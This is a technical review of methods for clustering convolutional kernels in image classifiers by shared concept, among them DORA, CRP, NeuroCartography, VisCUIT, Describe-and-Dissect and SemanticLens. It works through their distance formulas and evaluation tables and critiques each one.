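DORA's formula, the sine of half the angle between two vectors, is also better suited than CRP's $1-\cos$ to algorithms that treat distances geometrically. For three vectors at 0°, 30° and 60°, $1-\cos$ gives 0.13 for each neighbouring pair and 0.5 for the outer pair, so going directly from the first to the third is longer than going through the second. The sine formula gives 0.26 and 0.5, so the direct route is shorter. The direct route is guaranteed never to be longer in DORA's layer-wise version, where each unit has one fixed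 vector, but not in the pairwise version, where a unit's vector changes with its partner.

### One number per image or a whole map

The two methods differ most clearly on the kernels for the headboard and the foot of a bed. CRP gives them the largest possible distance because their maps never overlap, while DORA ignores location and gives them a distance of 0 if they always respond together. DORA's distance is better for a rule about bedrooms, which needs only one condition for "bed".

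DORA ignores location, so it could put kernels for different objects close together if those objects appear in the same photographs. For example, kernels for toilets and for washbasins may respond to many of the same bathrooms, but in different parts of the picture. CRP would tend to separate these kernels. Neither method can reliably separate kernels for cabinets and walls, because cabinets and walls often appear in the same part of the same photographs.

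The methods also average at different stages. CRP compares the maps on each image and then averages the similarities, while DORA averages the activations first and then compares them. DORA therefore gives the same average to a kernel that responds at 8 to half of another's top images and at 0 to the rest as to one that responds at 4 to all of them. The first pattern could mean that the other kernel is polysemantic, which neither method's average can show.

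### Synthetic top images

A dataset can reveal a kernel's concept only if it contains examples of it. Bykov and colleagues illustrate this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text on a large, unreleased dataset. Unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of one version responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* images, so the unit's top images there suggest a different concept. A synthetic top image does show *Star Wars*, and a separate search for text that strongly affects the unit supports this interpretation.

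Any grouping based on ImageNet photographs, whether it compares feature maps or averages, would place unit 744 according to its response to the wrong things. This problem is much smaller when the top images come from the network's own training set, as in NeSyFOLD-G.

To make a synthetic top image, Bykov and colleagues start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to increase the unit's activation. Before each adjustment they randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly, which makes the result less noisy and easier to interpret. Different starting points give different images, which replace the photographs in the distance formula. The name DORA ("Data-agnOstic Representation Analysis") refers to this version, which needs no dataset.

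Without a dataset, however, there is no mean or standard deviation for standardising the activations, so a strong unit can pull others towards it, as in the (8, 20) and (2, 80) example. Bykov and colleagues checked how much this matters by comparing synthetic and natural distances between all 1,000 outputs of a ResNet18. The two agreed best when the photographs came from large blocks and the synthetic images had gone through many adjustments. The researchers also say that people generally find photographs easier to understand.

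### Tests against the meanings of class names

Nobody knows for certain what a kernel means, so testing whether nearby kernels have similar meanings is hard. Bykov and colleagues therefore tested their distance on the output layer, where each unit has a known class. They describe the test as a comparison with human judgement, but they used four distances between class names instead of human ratings of pairs.

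Three of these come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The shortest-path distance counts the steps between two entries, and the Leacock–Chodorow distance takes a logarithm of roughly that count. The Wu–Palmer distance depends on how far down the hierarchy the two branches separate:

$$d_{\mathrm{WP}}(a,b)=1-\frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(\text{closest shared ancestor})}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}$$

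Two dog breeds at depth 10 with a shared ancestor at depth 9 would have a distance of 0.1. A breed at depth 10 and a ship at depth 8, with a shared ancestor at depth 3, would have a distance of 0.67. The fourth distance compares the names' Word2Vec vectors, which an algorithm learns from how words occur in text.

Bykov and colleagues computed the correlation between each of these four distances and the distances between output units, then averaged the four correlations. They used eight networks trained on ImageNet and eight trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. For comparison, they tried three standard distances that use a unit's activations on every image in the dataset. Their version of the Minkowski distance adds up the absolute differences between two units' activations. The Pearson distance replaces the cosine in DORA's formula with the correlation coefficient,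 and the Spearman distance uses the rank correlation instead.

| Distance between outputs | ImageNet networks | CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| DORA, photographs, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| DORA, photographs, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DORA, synthetic images, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| DORA, synthetic images, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |

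The layer-wise distance with photographs beat the three standard distances in all 16 networks. It used 50 photographs per unit, each the one that most activated the unit in a block of 200. Bykov and colleagues had tuned these settings on one of the networks, an ImageNet ResNet18, using the same four word-based distances. The tuning may have helped a little on that network, but it can't explain the results for the other 15.

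It is less clear that the gain comes from using the top images. The layer-wise distance also uses the responses of the whole layer, which none of the standard distances do. The pairwise version is a fairer comparison because it uses only the two units concerned, and it outperforms the Pearson distance by just 0.02 on average. Most of the layer-wise distance's gain may therefore come from its longer vectors.

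The better, layer-wise form of the synthetic version is 0.03 behind the Pearson distance on ImageNet and 0.06 behind on CIFAR-100, and the pairwise form is further behind. Bykov and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the synthetic version as "on par" with methods that need data. The result is still respectable for a method that uses no photographs, and it took only three synthetic images per unit.

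A perfect correlation would not be desirable, because words can be close in meaning even when the things they name look different. Bykov and colleagues point this out, though they cite studies in which visual and semantic similarity tend to go together. The test also provides little direct evidence about kernels, because training pushes each output towards one named class, while a kernel in an earlier layer has no assigned concept and may represent several.

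### Finding planted digits

In the second test, Bykov and colleagues checked whether the distances could expose units with an unusual concept. They trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of ordinary photographs from Tiny ImageNet and the ten classes of handwritten digits from MNIST. They then gave the distances between the 210 outputs to five standard outlier-detection algorithms, without indicating which outputs were digits.

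The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that an algorithm ranks a randomly chosen digit output as more unusual than a randomly chosen photograph output. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

| Distance between outputs | Angle-based | Feature bagging | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | One-class SVM | Mean |
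|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pearson | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| DORA, photographs, pairwise | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| DORA, photographs, layer-wise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DORA, synthetic images, pairwise | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
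| DORA, synthetic images, layer-wise | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

On average, three of DORA's four versions beat the standard distances, and the pairwise version with photographs did best. But the choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the choice of distance. The Pearson distance gets a perfect score with a one-class SVM but is close to chance with the local outlier factor. No version of DORA is best for every purpose. The layer-wise distance clearly won the comparison with class names but scores only 0.67 with a one-class SVM.

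The task was also fairly easy, because white digits on a black background look nothing like ordinary photographs. All the digits came from one network and one dataset, so the averages don't show how well the method would find a subtler anomaly.

### Shared stripes and shared watermarks

Because DORA compares units on a small set of images, a person can look at those images to see why two units are close. Bykov and colleagues did this for two surprising pairs of outputs in a ResNet18. In one pair, "zebra" and "lionfish" respond strongly to each other's top images, which share black and white stripes. The network responds to a real visual similarity between the two animals, even though WordNet would place them far apart.

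Brooms and safes don't look alike, but the "broom" and "safe" outputs are close because the images that strongly activate both have watermarks. The network has learned to treat a watermark as evidence for both classes, presumably because many of its training photographs of brooms and safes had one.

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested whether this was specific to one network. They added a random string of seven characters to each of 998 ImageNet images and measured how well every class output in 20 networks could separate the marked images from the originals. Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. The classes most sensitive to Chinese characters included "broom", "safe", "monitor" and "apron", which have no natural connection with text. The classes most sensitive to the other character types were ones such as "web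 site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to Chinese watermarks.

CRP revealed the same problem in individual kernels. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a safe and found a set of filters in a VGG-16 that were active on its watermark. The images that most activate one of these, filter 361, show thin white lines such as whiskers and spiders' webs, but no watermarks. The images in which the filter is most relevant to the network's output mostly show written characters. The network uses this filter for "safe", "mop", "whistle", "can opener" and several other classes. It also uses the filter legitimately to recognise a puma's whiskers, so deleting the filter could damage other classifications.

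It is safer to name a group after whatever appears in the images that activate all its members than after the members' usual meanings. This gives "stripes" for "zebra" and "lionfish", and "watermark" for "broom" and "safe". The label "broom and safe" would be wrong, even though the two kernels really are similar.

The watermarks also allowed a test of a cluster of kernels that didn't depend on human interpretation of images. Bykov and colleagues applied the synthetic, layer-wise distance to the 512 kernels at the end of a ResNet18. Kernel 154, whose synthetic images resemble Chinese characters, was among the outliers. They then added random Chinese characters to ordinary photographs, and the kernel's activation separated marked photographs from unmarked ones with an AUC of 0.94. Its closest neighbours were also unusually sensitive to the characters. This is good evidence that the clustered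 kernels share a concept, since the distances came from synthetic images and the test used photographs with known watermarks.

DORA found similar clusters in two other networks. In MobileNetV2, four of 13 outliers had synthetic images that resembled Chinese characters. In DenseNet121, one outlier detected Chinese characters. Another kernel detected Latin text, but it counted as an outlier only when the cutoff was widened from the top 1% of kernels to the top 3.5%. Retraining DenseNet121 on chest X-rays lowered the Latin-text kernel's AUC only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

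An outlier kernel is not necessarily suspicious. Of six outliers in CLIP, only one had an obviously odd concept, plain white backgrounds, and the others seemed to respond to rare but natural things. The search can also miss a widespread fault. If a large share of a layer's kernels responded to watermarks, they would be close to one another and none would stand out.

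## NeuroCartography and VisCUIT: grouping kernels by shared image patches

If two kernels detect the same thing, they should share many of their top images, so one can compare the lists of top images directly, without measuring how each kernel responds to the other's top images. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) uses this comparison as the first of two steps in a system that displays the kernels of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, as clusters. *VisCUIT* describes a later tool for finding biases in image classifiers, which looks for similar patches instead of images that appear on both lists.

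### Overlapping lists of top images

For each kernel, Park and colleagues keep the 200 images, out of ImageNet's 1.2 million, on which the kernel's feature map has the highest maximum. If $X_i$ is kernel $i$'s list, the overlap between two kernels is their Jaccard similarity, the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(i,j)=\frac{|X_i\cap X_j|}{|X_i\cup X_j|}$$

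This is intersection over union applied to sets of images. NeuroCartography crops patches from the images to show users what a kernel responds to, but it groups kernels by whole images.

Suppose kernels A, B and C each have four top images. A has images a, b, c and d, B has b, c, d and e, and C has d, f, g and h. A and B share three of their five distinct images, so their similarity is 0.6. A and C share one of seven, so their similarity is about 0.14.

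Unlike the cosine similarity of feature maps, this measure would be close to zero by chance. Two random lists of 200 images out of 1.2 million would share 0.03 images on average, so even a small overlap is evidence that two kernels have something in common.

The fixed length of the lists is a weakness. If only 50 images contain what a kernel detects, its list still includes 150 that don't. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids a fixed number for this reason. To score how alike a unit's images are, it weights every image by how strongly the image activates the unit.

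### Hashing instead of comparing every pair

Park and colleagues wanted to avoid comparing every pair of kernels, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of kernels. They use min-hashing, which puts all the images in a random order and records which of each kernel's top images comes first. Here are three random orders for the example:

| Random order | First for A | First for B | First for C |
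|---|---|---|---|
| g, c, a, e, h, b, d, f | c | c | g |
| e, h, b, a, g, d, f, c | b | e | h |
| f, d, a, c, b, h, e, g | d | d | f |

The probability that two kernels record the same image equals their Jaccard similarity. Each of the five images on A's or B's list is equally likely to come first. The two kernels record the same image if that first image is one of the three they share, which happens with probability 3/5.

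The next step, locality-sensitive hashing, divides the random orders into $b$ bands of $r$ orders each. Two kernels land in the same bucket if they agree on every order in a band, and one shared bucket is enough to group them. The probability of this is

$$P=1-\left(1-J^{\,r}\right)^{b}$$

With ten bands of three orders, A and B have a 91% chance of sharing a bucket, while A and C have a 3% chance. Park and colleagues use 2,000 bands of three, which gives these probabilities for two lists of 200 images:

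| Images in common | Jaccard similarity | Chance of sharing a bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 27 | 0.07 | 53% |
| 40 | 0.11 | 94% |
| 60 | 0.18 | over 99.9% |

The hashing therefore acts as a soft threshold at about 27 shared images. Park and colleagues chose three orders per band after trying two to five and looking at how coherent the patches in the resulting clusters were.

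At this scale, hashing probably saves no work. For each kernel, finding which of its 200 images comes first in each of 6,000 orders takes about 1.2 million steps. Checking one kernel's list against another's takes about 200 steps, so comparing all pairs would take fewer steps in any layer with fewer than about 12,000 kernels, and the largest layer of InceptionV1 has 1,024. The comparison was not the slow part anyway. About ten of the 24 hours that Park and colleagues allow for the whole computation were spent running the images through the network twice.

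### Splitting the groups by location

Kernels for cars and kernels for roads share many top images, so the first step may group them. The second step separates them by where they respond. For each group, Park and colleagues sample up to 100 images from its members' lists. On each image, they mark every position where a kernel's feature map is above zero, then compute the Jaccard similarity between two kernels' marked positions. They hash again, with 20 bands of 15, and keep two kernels together if they share a bucket on at least one image.

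That last condition is lenient. Two kernels whose active regions overlap by 0.9 on a single image have a 99% chance of staying together, even if they don't overlap on any of the other 99. NeSyFOLD-G averages over ten images, so one good match is not enough. The chance also grows with the number of images on which the kernels overlap. An overlap of 0.6 gives a 1% chance of sharing a bucket if it occurs on one image, and about 61% if it occurs on all 100.

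Marking every position above zero also discards the strength of the response. Park and colleagues describe the marked positions as highly activated, but a response of 0.1 counts as much as a response of 9. The maps (9, 0.1, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 9, 0) have an overlap of 1, although their cosine similarity is 0.02.

The two steps give different results for InceptionV1's curve detectors, early-layer kernels that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. The first step groups them because they share top images, and the second separates them because curves of different orientations lie in different places in those images. Which result is better depends on whether the reader wants one group for all curves or a separate group for each orientation, such as curves that face left.

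### When kernels for one concept share no images

Two kernels can also detect the same concept without sharing any top images. Suppose a concept appears in 1,300 images, about the size of one ImageNet class, and two kernels respond to all of them about equally strongly. Small differences then decide which 200 images each kernel ranks highest. If the two lists are like random samples of the 1,300, they share about 31 images, and the kernels have a 69% chance of sharing a bucket. If the concept appears in 13,000 images, the lists share about three, and the chance falls to 0.1%.

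Real kernels for the same concept probably share more top images than this, and NeuroCartography does find clusters for common concepts such as dog faces. Still, the more common a concept is, the more easily the first step can miss a pair. The second step cannot correct this, because it only splits groups. A method that compares feature maps on one kernel's top images, as NeSyFOLD-G does, could still find the pair, because those images only have to activate the second kernel and need not be among its own top images.

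Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, ran into a similar problem when they compared kernels from different networks. They solved it by using a random 10% of ImageNet. In the example, this would leave about 1,300 of the 13,000 images, so two lists of 200 would again share about 31.

### The neuron embedding

NeuroCartography also gives every kernel a vector, called its neuron embedding, and uses these vectors to draw all the kernels on a flat map. The embedding starts from the same lists of top images as the clustering. Clusters should contain kernels in one layer that detect the same thing, while the map should place kernels for related concepts, such as a dog's face and its tail, close together even if they are in different layers.

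For each image, Park and colleagues list the kernels that have it among their top 200, shuffle the list, and take neighbouring kernels as related pairs. Kernels that share many images form pairs more often. Training then adjusts the vectors $V$ to minimise

$$J_{\text{emb}}=-\sum_{(i,j)}\Big[\log\sigma(V_i\cdot V_j)+\sum_{m=1}^{10}\log\big[\sigma(-V_i\cdot V_m)\,\sigma(-V_j\cdot V_m)\big]\Big]$$

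Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and each $m$ is a kernel chosen at random from the same layer. The first term pulls related pairs together, and the others push random pairs apart. UMAP then reduces the vectors to two dimensions.

The vectors also reflect indirect links, so two kernels with no top images in common can be close together if both share images with a third. The embedding can therefore recover some pairs that the clustering misses. But it doesn't account for where in an image each kernel responds, so kernels for cars and roads may also be neighbours.

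The clustering and the map can disagree about a single kernel. NeuroCartography puts kernel 734 in a cluster for dog faces, but on the map the kernel is some distance from the rest of that cluster and closer to kernels for furry bodies and furry heads. A few kernels that detect watermarks are far from all the others on the map. Watermarks can appear on pictures of anything, so these kernels share images mainly with one another. Here the clustering agrees with the map, since four watermark kernels in the last of InceptionV1's main layers are in one cluster.

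Neither result can divide a polysemantic kernel. For example, one InceptionV1 kernel responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot split it and assign each part to its own cluster.

### What people saw in the clusters

Park and colleagues tested how coherent the clusters were with 244 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each of the 99 questions represented six kernels by their example patches. In 43% of the questions, five of the kernels came from a NeuroCartography cluster and the sixth was an "intruder" chosen at random from the rest of the network. Another 43% had the same format but used clusters the researchers had picked by hand. In the remaining 14%, all six kernels were chosen at random.

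Participants knew that each question contained either three to five related kernels or only random ones. They selected the kernels that formed a coherent cluster, if they saw one, and gave it a short label. Nobody told them how many unrelated kernels to expect, so they could not just pick the odd one out. An average of 42 people completed each 11-question questionnaire, and the study collected 3,374 judgements.

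| | Random kernels | NeuroCartography | Picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels wrongly included | 30.6% ± 3.1 | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 6.1% ± 1.2 |
| AUC for telling members from intruders | 0.50 (chance) | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.97 ± 0.04 |
| Similarity of people's labels | 0.30 (labels from different clusters) | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |

The figure for random kernels shows that people readily see patterns that aren't there. If 30.6% is the share of kernels that people selected, and everyone who reported a cluster chose three to five of the six kernels, then people reported a cluster among unrelated kernels in 37% to 61% of their answers. Against that baseline, it is a good result that people included the intruder only 11.8% of the time, though this is about twice the rate for clusters picked by hand.

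For the AUC, Park and colleagues scored each kernel by the share of people who included it, counting only those who had reported a cluster. A set would still score well if most people saw nothing coherent in it, as long as the few who did chose the right kernels. Park and colleagues don't report how often people saw no cluster in NeuroCartography's groups.

To score how closely people's labels agreed in meaning, Park and colleagues used a language model to turn each label into a vector, then averaged the cosine similarity between different people's labels for the same set. People described NeuroCartography's clusters more consistently than chance, but less consistently than the hand-picked ones.

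This is direct evidence that the clusters are coherent, and it is stronger than any for NeSyFOLD-G's groups. It applies only to clusters with at least five kernels, because smaller ones had too few to make up a question. The intruders were also fairly easy to spot, since a random kernel could come from a much earlier layer and respond to simple textures, which would stand out among five dog faces. The study therefore supports the claim that kernels in a cluster have more in common with each other than with a random kernel, but it does not show that the boundaries between clusters are right. Testing that would require an intruder from a neighbouring cluster, such as a road kernel among car kernels.

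A similar test in the 2022 study gives another reason for caution. Park and colleagues ran it with 260 people, but formed the groups by applying k-means to neuron embeddings instead of comparing feature maps. Groups from a single VGG-16 had an AUC of 0.90, and groups that mixed kernels from different networks and stages of training had 0.86. The first figure is almost the same as NeuroCartography's 0.91, although the embedding tends to group related concepts as well as identical ones. The comparison is not controlled, because the networks and participants differed, but it suggests that a test with random intruders may not distinguish a group for dog faces from a group for dogs in general. The label scores might not either, since the 2022 study treats "vehicle wheels", "cars" and "trucks" as similar labels.

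Both studies also showed people only the patches that activate each kernel most. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, found that using only the strongest activations makes an intruder test easier. They tested themselves on 56 features of a small language model, with five text excerpts per question, so chance was 20%. They found the intruder 78% of the time when the other excerpts came from a feature's strongest activations, but 65% of the time when they came from its whole range of activations. A cluster of kernels could likewise look more coherent in its top patches than in images that activate it moderately.

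### VisCUIT's learned similarity

VisCUIT compares the appearance of patches, so two kernels can match without sharing an image. Its demonstration uses a ResNet50 trained to recognise smiling faces, with training photographs chosen so that black hair and smiling often occurred together. The tool shows which kernels are active on groups of images that the classifier often misclassifies. When a user points at one of these kernels, VisCUIT highlights others that respond to similar patches, so the user can skip duplicates.

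To get the patches, VisCUIT takes the ten images that activate each kernel most and cuts 32 random squares of 30 by 30 pixels from each. It runs these squares through the classifier and keeps the ten that activate the kernel most strongly.

A second network, which starts as a copy of the classifier, then learns to turn each patch into a vector of length 1. Its training data consist of 10,000 pairs of patches from the same kernel and 10,000 from different kernels. Training minimises

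$$-\sum_{\text{same kernel}}\log(V_i\cdot V_j)-\sum_{\text{different kernels}}\log(1-V'_i\cdot V'_j)$$

The first sum is smallest when patches from the same kernel have a similarity of 1, and the second when patches from different kernels have a similarity of 0.

This objective has a drawback. Two kernels that both detect mouths are different kernels, so training pushes their patches apart, even though these are the kernels VisCUIT should group. The effect is small if such pairs are rare. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the ideal score for two patches is the probability that they came from the same kernel. If a share $q$ of the kernels detect mouths and their patches look alike, two mouth patches make up a share $q$ of the same-kernel pairs and about $q^2$ of the others. The ideal score is therefore

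$$\frac{q}{q+q^2}=\frac{1}{1+q}$$

This is 0.99 with 1% of kernels and 0.83 with 20%. The second value is below VisCUIT's threshold of 0.9, so the mouth kernels would all stay separate. A high share is more plausible in a network trained only on faces than in one trained on ImageNet.

The researchers chose such a high threshold to avoid mixing concepts, which is reasonable for a tool for finding the causes of errors. If VisCUIT fails to group two mouth kernels, the user looks at mouths twice, but if it groups a mouth kernel with a hair kernel, the user may overlook the hair kernel, which could be the source of the bias. The paper reports no results for other thresholds and no test of whether people find the clusters coherent.

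### Why the order of the kernels matters

VisCUIT forms clusters by going through the active kernels one at a time. It compares each kernel's patches with patches sampled from every existing cluster. If the best match scores above 0.9, the kernel joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one. Kernels never move afterwards, so the result can depend on the order of the kernels.

Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.92, B and C 0.91, and A and C 0.70. A kernel's score with a cluster could be its average similarity to the members or its similarity to the closest member. The paper does not specify which, but the order matters either way.

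| Order | Average similarity | Closest member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | {A, B}, {C} | {A, B, C} |
| C, B, A | {B, C}, {A} | {A, B, C} |
| A, C, B | {A, B}, {C} | {A, B}, {C} |

In the first row, B joins A. C's average similarity to the two is only 0.81, so it starts its own cluster. Starting with C leaves A out instead. With the closest-member rule, all three kernels end up together if B comes second, because B links the other two. If B comes last, A and C already have separate clusters, and B can join only one of them.

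Sampling patches from each cluster adds more variation, since two runs in the same order may draw different patches. One could check how stable the clusters are by repeating the clustering in many random orders and counting how often each pair of kernels ends up together. Pairs that nearly always share a cluster depend little on the order, while a kernel like B would be grouped with different kernels from run to run.

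## Grouping kernels by the meaning of their top images

The learned patch similarity in *VisCUIT* comes from a network that starts as a copy of the classifier under study. Other methods run each kernel's top images through a separate model, trained on far more images, and compare the resulting descriptions or vectors. Two kernels can then match even if they share no top images and respond in different parts of the frame. For example, the kernels for the two ends of a bed could both get the description "bed".

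### Turning top images into words

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues describe each kernel in three steps, using a method they call Describe-and-Dissect.

1. They collect the images with the highest average activation, including close-up crops of the regions where the kernel is most active.
2. BLIP, a captioning model, describes each image, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo condenses what the captions have in common into five candidate descriptions.
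3. An image generator makes ten pictures for each candidate. The winning candidate is the one whose pictures score best on two counts combined, how strongly they activate the kernel and how closely they resemble the original top images.

The third step helps rule out coincidences. If a kernel's top images all show skiers on snow, generated pictures of empty snowfields can show whether the kernel still responds without a skier.

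To group kernels, Bai and colleagues go back to the five candidates. CLIP turns each candidate into a vector, and the similarity of two kernels is the average over all 25 pairs of candidates:

$$S(k,k')=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{a=1}^{5}\sum_{b=1}^{5} t_{k,a}\cdot t_{k',b}$$

Here $t_{k,a}$ is the vector for kernel $k$'s candidate $a$. If the vectors have length 1, each product is a cosine similarity. Two kernels count as similar if they score at least 0.8, and each kernel belongs to only one group. Bai and colleagues don't explain which group a kernel joins when it matches two.

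### How strict is a threshold of 0.8?

A threshold of 0.8 is much less strict for CLIP's text vectors than for the feature maps in NeSyFOLD-G. Other experiments by Bai and colleagues give some points of comparison.

| Texts compared | Average CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| A class name and the method's description of the output for that class | 0.76 |
| The word "depictions" and people's descriptions of a kernel | 0.79 |
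| Two people's descriptions of the same kernel | 0.79 |
| The method's descriptions of the same kernel with two different captioning models | 0.87 |

The second and third rows come from 103 kernels, chosen because at least two of the three people who described each one roughly agreed. "Depictions" could describe any picture, yet it scores almost 0.8. Two vague descriptions could therefore pass the threshold without having much in common, and two people's accurate descriptions of one kernel could fail. Averaging 25 pairs makes the score steadier but doesn't lower this baseline. The scale also depends heavily on the text model. With MPNet instead, two people's descriptions of the same kernel averaged only 0.12.

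The similarity of two outputs' descriptions also only roughly predicts the similarity of their top images. The correlation between the two was 0.44 for 500 random pairs of outputs from a ResNet-50. Most random pairs are unrelated, however, so this correlation is weak evidence about the close pairs that matter for grouping.

### Groups in a satellite-image network

Bai and colleagues grouped the kernels in the second layer of Tile2Vec, a ResNet-18 that turns aerial photographs of land into vectors. A random forest, a collection of decision trees, uses the vectors to recognise 27 types of land cover, most of them crops. GPT sorted the groups into six broader categories, such as forest, urban land and farmland. No group fell under shrubland or water. Bai and colleagues suggest that shrubland looks too much like farmland, and that water is too rare, at about 0.3% of the images.

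They found that larger groups tended to have more interpretable concepts, while the concepts for small groups were often vague or irrelevant to the task. They based this on their own reading of the descriptions, without ratings from other people.

The formula may account for part of the pattern. If a kernel's five candidates have an average similarity of 0.7 to one another, the kernel's score with an exact copy of itself is only (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.7)/25 = 0.76, so two such kernels can never reach 0.8 with each other. The rule therefore tends to leave out kernels with inconsistent descriptions, which are likely to be the hardest to interpret.

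### Removing the ungrouped kernels

Bai and colleagues then removed the kernels whose concept matched no other kernel's, treating them as uninterpretable. For comparison, they removed the same number of kernels at random. They ran two tests, each one layer at a time. In the first, they retrained the random forest after each removal, and in the second, they left it unchanged. With no kernels removed, accuracy was 71.6%.

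| Layer | Share removed | Retrained: random | Retrained: ungrouped | Not retrained: random | Not retrained: ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 70.1% | 71.8% | 66.6% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 59% (51% in the second test) | 70.0% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 56.0% |
| 5 | 56% (57% in the second test) | 71.0% | 71.8% | 56.0% | 60.5% |

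Removing the ungrouped kernels barely reduced accuracy after retraining, which shows that the remaining kernels carry enough information to recognise land cover. Without retraining, accuracy fell by 1 to 22 percentage points, so the original classifier did depend on the ungrouped kernels in most layers.

Removing ungrouped kernels did less damage than removing random ones in all ten comparisons. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretable kernels matter more to the network. But an ungrouped kernel can still be interpretable, since it could be the only one that detects, say, irrigation circles. Some ungrouped kernels may also be nearly inactive, which would make them hard to describe and harmless to remove.

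A second experiment removed kernels by label from a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. In the last block of layers, 42% of the kernels had the label "fishing". Removing them left overall accuracy at 95.26% and did not change accuracy on any of the ten classes. Removing the 30% labelled "pink" or "purple" cut overall accuracy to 24.33%, and accuracy on six classes fell to zero.

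Bai and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a spurious association with pink and purple, but there are other possible explanations. They did not remove a random 30% of the kernels for comparison, so some of the damage may come from losing so many. The images they searched for top images also included ordinary photographs from ImageNet and another collection. A kernel labelled "fishing" may respond to photographs of people fishing but not to any satellite image, which would explain why removing it had no effect. The "pink" kernels could likewise respond to something else in satellite images. A label describes a kernel's role only if the top images resemble the images the network is meant to classify.

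### SemanticLens: comparing vectors

Words are not needed to compare meanings. SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, represents each kernel by a vector. They crop the kernel's top images to the relevant part, using CRP, and run them through a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data. They use versions of CLIP, and also DINOv2, which learned from images alone. If $v_{k,i}$ is the model's vector for kernel $k$'s top image $i$, the kernel's own vector is the average over its $n$ top images:

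$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_{k,i}$$

The similarity of two kernels is the cosine similarity of their vectors. Because the vectors come from the same foundation model, one can compare kernels from different layers or networks, which is impossible with feature maps of different sizes.

Dreyer and colleagues define three more measures:

- **Redundancy** is a property of a set of kernels. For each kernel, one finds its similarity to the most similar other kernel, then averages these values over the set.
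- **Clarity** is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of a single kernel's top images.
- **Polysemanticity** comes from splitting a kernel's top images into two clusters and adding up the vectors in each. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sums.

Suppose the foundation model's vectors have only two entries, clocks are at (1, 0) and cauliflowers at (0, 1). Three kernels have four top images each:

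| Kernel | Image vectors | Kernel's vector | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks | (1, 0) four times | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Clocks and cauliflowers | (1, 0) twice, (0, 1) twice | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | 1 |
| Something in between | (0.71, 0.71) four times | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |

The mixed kernel has a similarity of 0.71 with the clock kernel but 1 with the third kernel, with which it shares no concept. Averaging has placed it at a point where none of its images lie. An exact match like this is unlikely with hundreds of entries per vector, but the example shows why checking polysemanticity before grouping is useful. A kernel with a high polysemanticity score could go into two groups, one for each cluster of its images.

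Redundancy measures how close the nearest neighbours are, not how many groups there are. A layer with 256 pairs of identical kernels and a layer with 512 copies of one kernel both have a redundancy of 1, but the first has 256 groups and the second has only one.

The effect of a fixed similarity threshold can depend on how the network was trained. In a ResNet34 that Dreyer and colleagues trained on a small part of ImageNet, redundancy was 84%, so the average kernel had a neighbour with a similarity of 0.84. When they added a penalty that encouraged kernels to be inactive on most images, redundancy fell to 45%. A threshold of 0.8 would probably group far fewer kernels in the network trained with the penalty. The penalty reduced redundancy in three of the four networks they tested, but increased it slightly in a version of VGG-13.

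### Checking the measures against people

Dreyer and colleagues tested similarity by showing participants three sets of ten top images, two from one kernel and the third from another, and asking them to find the odd one out. Participants were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Choosing by the foundation model's vectors gave the right answer in over 97% of cases.

The human figure comes from 59 of the 108 completed questionnaires. Dreyer and colleagues discarded questionnaires with accuracy below 55% and those in which confidence did not fall as the sets became more alike. They point out that workers on Mechanical Turk have a reason to hurry, so careful participants might do better. The vectors' advantage may therefore be smaller than it looks.

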